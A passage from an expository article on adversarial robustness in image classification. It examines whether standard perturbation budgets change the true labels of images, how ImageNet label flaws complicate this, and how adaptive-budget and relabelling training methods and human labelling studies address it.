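A pattern over the whole picture can also suggest a different object. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Co, de Maupeou and colleagues added the kind of patterns used in computer graphics to create natural-looking textures. In an example cited by Tramèr and colleagues, such a pattern at 16/255 makes a photograph of a tabby cat resemble a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

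Tramèr and colleagues treat the pattern in the picture as a meaningful change, while Co and colleagues present "shower curtain" as a network's mistake about a cat. The published numbers are the network's probabilities, so we can't tell from them what people would see. But the result does depend on the list of classes. The network's answer changed because it gave "shower curtain" a probability of 0.236 and "tabby" 0.157. It also gave 0.122 to "tiger cat" and 0.075 to "Egyptian cat". The three cat classes add up to 0.354, so with a single class for cats the network would still have been right.

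### A thousand classes

Broad classes are easier to preserve than narrow ones. A change to the coat pattern can turn a tabby into a tiger cat, for example, but the picture still shows a cat. A budget that preserves labels across nine broad animal classes may therefore be too large for ImageNet's thousand classes.

The experiments described here used broad classes or choices between very different classes. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet classes because a typical person may not recognise, for example, a Chesapeake Bay retriever. The results therefore provide little evidence about the more specific labels that the ImageNet benchmark scores.

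Some of those labels are hard to define even before an attack. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, identified 151 problematic classes, including "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglasses" and "sunglass". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a handful of class pairs as visually indistinguishable. For such a pair, the label-changing distance has no clear meaning, because people cannot consistently tell when a picture has moved from one class to the other.

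Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images, which researchers normally use for testing, show objects from more than one class. One image labeled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes. An attacker who makes the mouse less prominent leaves a picture with several defensible labels, only one of which counts as correct.

Other labels are wrong. All the validation images in the class "canoe" show kayaks, and only 2% of those in "black-footed ferret" show that species. In such cases the label oracle's answer differs from the dataset's label before the attacker has changed anything. A human study of altered ImageNet pictures would need people to label the originals too, as the CIFAR-10 study did, to separate these errors from the effects of the attack.

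Using the full list of classes also removes the gap between them. Yang and colleagues found a wide gap in Restricted ImageNet, but they merged classes, left out a few duplicates and shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. The shrinking probably did not create the gap. If each small pixel is an average of several original ones, the difference between two small pixels cannot exceed the largest difference between the corresponding original pixels, so the L∞ gap at full size is at least as large.

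With all thousand classes, however, the gap is zero. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical validation images with different labels, and 797 validation images with an identical copy in the training set under another label. The 29 pairs force a classifier to make only 29 errors among 50,000 validation images, or 0.06%. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between the thousand classes with the duplicates removed.

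Testing the usual budgets on all thousand classes would require labellers who can tell the classes apart, and even experts have trouble with some of the original photographs. An expert who relabelled the validation images in the class "mink" for Kisel and colleagues judged 30% of them too unclear to identify.

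## Setting budgets and training targets that respect the label

A fixed ε gives every image the same budget, even though some images can change class at smaller budgets than others, as low-contrast photographs can compared with high-contrast ones. Removing invalid images from a benchmark corrects the score but doesn't change the training. Several research groups have instead tried to change the training, most directly by giving each image its own budget.

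### A budget for each image

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) adjusts each training image's budget during training. After a few passes through the data at 8/255 for every image, the training program attacks each image with slightly more than its current budget. If the network still gives the original label, the program raises the budget. If the attack succeeds, the program attacks again at the current budget, keeps that budget if the network withstands the attack, and otherwise lowers it. The budget changes gradually, so if it is 8/255 and the network withstands an attack at 9.9/255, it moves only a tenth of the way, to 8.19/255.

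On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. A larger network improved on both measures. On ImageNet, where the comparison network trained at a fixed 16/255, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 50.89% to 61.52% at 4/255 but fell by thirteen percentage points at 16/255.

These scores treat the original label as correct everywhere in a fixed ball, so they can't show whether the new budgets respect the label. The evidence that they do is a set of example images. Photographs with small budgets look ambiguous and turn into something else at 16/255, while those with large budgets still show their class. However, the average budget on CIFAR-10 settled at about 11/255, above the 8/255 at which people see a new class in some photographs. In the ImageNet runs no budget could fall below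 4/255, so the method could not set a small enough budget for any image whose label changes within that distance.

Balaji and colleagues justify the method by claiming that the balls around images of different classes overlap at the usual budgets. The measured gaps show that this is wrong for the images in CIFAR-10 itself, though it might hold for photographs outside the dataset. They give the example of a bird whose ball contains deer absent from the training set, but no human study supports it.

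Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, take the budget from the network's margin at an image, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong. The training program finds this change approximately. It runs an ordinary attack, then searches along the line from the original image through the attacked one for the point where the answer flips. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the network's boundary away from the image. The method, max-margin adversarial training, repeats this for every correctly classified image until its margin reaches a chosen maximum, d_max. For those images, the quantity to minimise is

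the sum of max{ 0, d_max − margin of x }

Misclassified images contribute an ordinary loss instead.

Ding and colleagues also explain why training with a fixed ε may fail to increase an image's margin. If ε is below the margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is above it, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow. In a CIFAR-10 experiment under L2, 37.8% of sampled training images still had a margin below 0.05 after training at a fixed ε of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

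The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under L∞.

| Training | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ε of 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 0.22% |
| Fixed ε of 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 1.54% |
| Fixed ε of 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 8.68% |
| Max-margin, d_max of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 0.81% |

Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 collapses, but max-margin training still works with a d_max of 32/255. In effect, it doesn't require robustness that the network can't achieve. This is useful when the right budget is unknown, but the robustness it does require depends on what is difficult for the network rather than on what people see.

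Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define robustness regions without using a network or balls. The region of an image x is everything closer to x than to any image of the opposite class, so regions are larger where the classes are farther apart. Like Chowdhury and Urner's reference classifier, their ideal classifier gives an image that the data distribution never produces the label of the nearest image it can produce. This classifier has the highest possible accuracy and assigns a single label throughout each region. No equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions that are larger everywhere.

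They prove that some simple methods approach this ideal as data accumulates, including a vote among the k nearest training examples, provided k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. Their only experiment used a synthetic dataset of overlapping circles with 20% of the labels flipped, and three batches of 20 test points. A classifier that met their conditions approached the best possible score of 80%, while one that violated them did not.

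### Why these radii can exceed the label-changing distance

None of these methods accounts for what the perturbed image shows. In the one-pixel example, where black is 0 and white is 1, the black pixel's label-changing distance is 0.2.

Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's rule, the black pixel's region extends to 0.5, halfway to the white one. Max-margin training with d_max = 0.5 leads to the same boundary. A threshold of 0.2 matches human labels, but it leaves the black pixel's margin 0.3 short of d_max. Moving the threshold to 0.5 removes the shortfall, so training pushes the network away from the human boundary. If adaptive training begins with a fixed budget of 0.3, the network has to learn to label everything up to 0.3 as dark. The black pixel's budget then starts above 0.2 and is never reduced, because no attack within it succeeds.

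The same thing would happen on real data. Any image less than half as far from x as the nearest image of another class is closer to x than to any image of another class. Every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from the training digits of other classes, so if the training set stands in for those classes, every test digit's region contains the ball of radius 0.4. When digits were altered by hand within that budget, people saw a new digit in 88% of them. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance is 0.220, so every test image would get a radius of at least 28/255, more than the 25/255 at which Sharif and colleagues' participants often misread the altered photographs.

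Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also define smaller regions, in which an image must be closer to x by a factor κ. With κ = 0.25, the black pixel's region would end at 0.2. But choosing that κ requires knowing where people's answers change, and we don't have that information.

A radius based on a network's margin can also be too small. Most of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network were still recognisable. An adaptive rule based only on the network's failures would shrink the budget for these images as well as for those that no longer showed their original class.

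### Changing the label that the network learns

Another approach keeps the large perturbation and changes the training target. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes Customized Adversarial Training, which both gives each image its own budget and lowers the certainty of the target label to match that budget.

Addepalli and colleagues designed oracle-aligned adversarial training for budgets such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some perturbed images keep their class and others lose it. The method alternates between two kinds of attack. The first raises the loss while keeping the image close to the original under a perceptual distance, which a neural network computes from its internal values. The result should still show the original class, so the original label remains the target. The second attack has no such constraint and may change the class, so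 the target for its images is a mixture of the network's predictions on the original and on a perturbed version, rather than the original label.

They report better robust accuracy than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. At the larger budget they rely on random-search attacks, which mostly leave the class intact. This is sensible, but it means the scores don't measure how the network handles images whose class has changed. The method also depends on the perceptual distance tracking human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma gives reason to doubt that it does, since a distance that tracked human judgement perfectly would already solve the classification task.

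Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the inherited label as a form of label noise. Like Pang and colleagues, they note that a perturbed image can show its class less clearly than the original, while ordinary adversarial training uses the same target for both. The mismatch tends to grow with ε, and a network that trains for long enough will memorise it. They use this to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They replace the original label, which treats one class as certain, with a network's predicted probabilities, after recalibrating these and mixing them with the original label. This improved robust accuracy on several datasets.

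Softened labels suit ambiguous images best. If a perturbed 3 looks like a 5 to everybody, the right target is "5", and a target of 70% "3" is wrong. The probabilities also come from a network, and an overly robust network would be confident of "3" on the images that most need a different label. Robust overfitting may have other causes too, so a gain in robust accuracy is only indirect evidence that the new labels are closer to what people see.

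### Protecting the object

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* restricts which pixels the training attack may change. A map marks the pixels that matter for recognising the object, and the training program sets the perturbation to zero there, so the network never has to ignore a change to those pixels. For bird photographs, the maps can come from outlines that people drew. For CIFAR-10, they come from another network and cover the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of its gradient. Test attacks may change every pixel.

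| CIFAR-10 network and training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial | 74.39% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, protected pixels | 82.34% | 72.40% | 60.15% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet, ordinary adversarial | 83.85% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet, protected pixels | 86.07% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

Ordinary accuracy rises in both cases, but the WideResNet loses nine points of robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, so the title's claim about robust accuracy fails there. Protecting the object also seems unlikely to explain the smaller network's gain, because a rival method reaches 34.89% at 8/255 with the same ResNet-18 by doing nearly the opposite. It shrinks the budget everywhere except in the important regions.

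In the paper's survey, 330 people each saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four altered by 1/255 to 8/255, and judged whether each picture was altered. More than 80% of the answers were right at 8/255, and most were right at 4/255. These figures measure how noticeable the changes were, not whether they changed the correct label. Asking which bird each picture showed would have tested the label, but only people who can tell 200 species apart could have answered.

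### Adding data that expose excessive invariance

An overly robust classifier can do well on MNIST partly because the digits are so uniform. To vary the digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained against an attacker that rotated and shifted each one slightly before adding an L∞ perturbation of up to ε. A tilted 3 may be much closer to some 8 than an upright 3 is, so these altered digits narrow the gap between classes and leave less room for a network to be robust at a large ε.

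Robust accuracy became harder to achieve as ε grew, as expected if the larger budgets change labels. The networks also agreed with people more often on digits whose label had changed within a budget of 0.4, but networks trained at large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network. The remedy requires knowing in advance which changes never affect the class. Small rotations and shifts are safe for digits, but nobody has a complete list of such changes for photographs.

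Rauter and colleagues trained MNIST networks directly on invariance-based adversarial examples, using the 500 automatically generated images that ten people had labelled. The last column of the table shows the networks' agreement with people's labels on the 100 hand-made images, some of which still show the original digit.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Hand-made images |
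| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Normal, then the 500 images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then the 500 images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Normal, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind of example and then the other partly undid the first round of training. Training on both together gave the best compromise if 43% to 90% of the attacks on a network are invariance-based. The network trained on both did not beat the specialised networks at their own tasks, and the normal network still agreed with people most often. When the 500 images had labels from the attack's algorithm instead of from people, the normal network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

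The two attack columns come from only 100 images each, and the scores fluctuated during training. At one point the network trained on both reached 87% and 76%, but choosing the stopping point by its test scores would overstate its performance. Some of the trade-off also comes from the training targets. When the ordinary attack at ε = 0.3 produces a new digit, the network is trained to keep the old label, while the human-labelled images train it to give the new one. A smaller ε for the ordinary attack would remove much of that contradiction.

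### Smaller budgets chosen by judgement

Researchers can also lower ε for a dataset that seems fragile. Teymourian and colleagues use 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of kidney cells, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true labels. They keep 8/255 for their other datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of colour images of colorectal tissue.

Lowering the budget can only reduce the number of label changes, so the choice is cautious. But they report no measurement to support it, and their reasoning seems to apply to PathMNIST as well, since they describe both medical datasets as having finer textures and shorter distances between classes than CIFAR-10. A machine-learning researcher is also poorly qualified to judge by eye whether a perturbed cell still belongs to its class. The label oracle for these images would have to be a group of pathologists, who might have trouble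 classifying even the unaltered images at that size.

### Measuring a label-preserving budget

Measuring directly whether a budget preserves labels would start with an attack designed only to change what people see. Attacks that stop as soon as they fool a network miss many label changes, and on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4, even a purpose-built algorithm did much worse than a person with an image editor. For photographs, a program would have to propose the changes, because few people could edit effectively by moving thousands of colour values a few steps each. Tramèr and colleagues suggest starting from adversarially trained networks. These networks still differ from people, so the search should use several of them and build on the altered images that volunteers begin to misread.

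The number of raters matters most for borderline images. Suppose people are evenly split between the original class and one new class. Such an image has no agreed label, yet it can pass the 70% rule for a changed one by luck:

| Raters per image | Votes needed | Chance of passing by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% |
| 40 | 28 | under 1% |

Twenty raters per image seems a reasonable minimum. They should come from outside the research team and be able to tell the classes apart.

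Raters also need a "no class" option. Without one, raters who can't recognize anything in an image have to guess, and researchers can't distinguish images that changed class from images that no longer belong to any class. This distinction matters because the two cases call for different training targets.

The unaltered photographs have to go through the same procedure, because people misread some of those too. As in Sharif and colleagues' study, no rater should see both versions of a photograph.

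None of this is prohibitively expensive. If 20 people rate each of two versions of 300 photographs, a study needs 12,000 judgements at one budget, or 120 people labelling 100 images each. If no label changed, we could be 95% confident that this attack can change the labels of fewer than about 1% of images. A better attack might still change more, so the altered images and the tools that made them should be public. The MNIST images are public, which allowed Rauter and colleagues to reuse them, but they note that the editing tool is not.

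Repeating the study at several values of ε would show how the share of changed labels varies with the budget. Benchmark designers could then state how large a share they accept and set the budget accordingly. The smallest change to a photograph that altered people's answers would be an upper limit on that photograph's budget. None of the adaptive methods has had such a limit.
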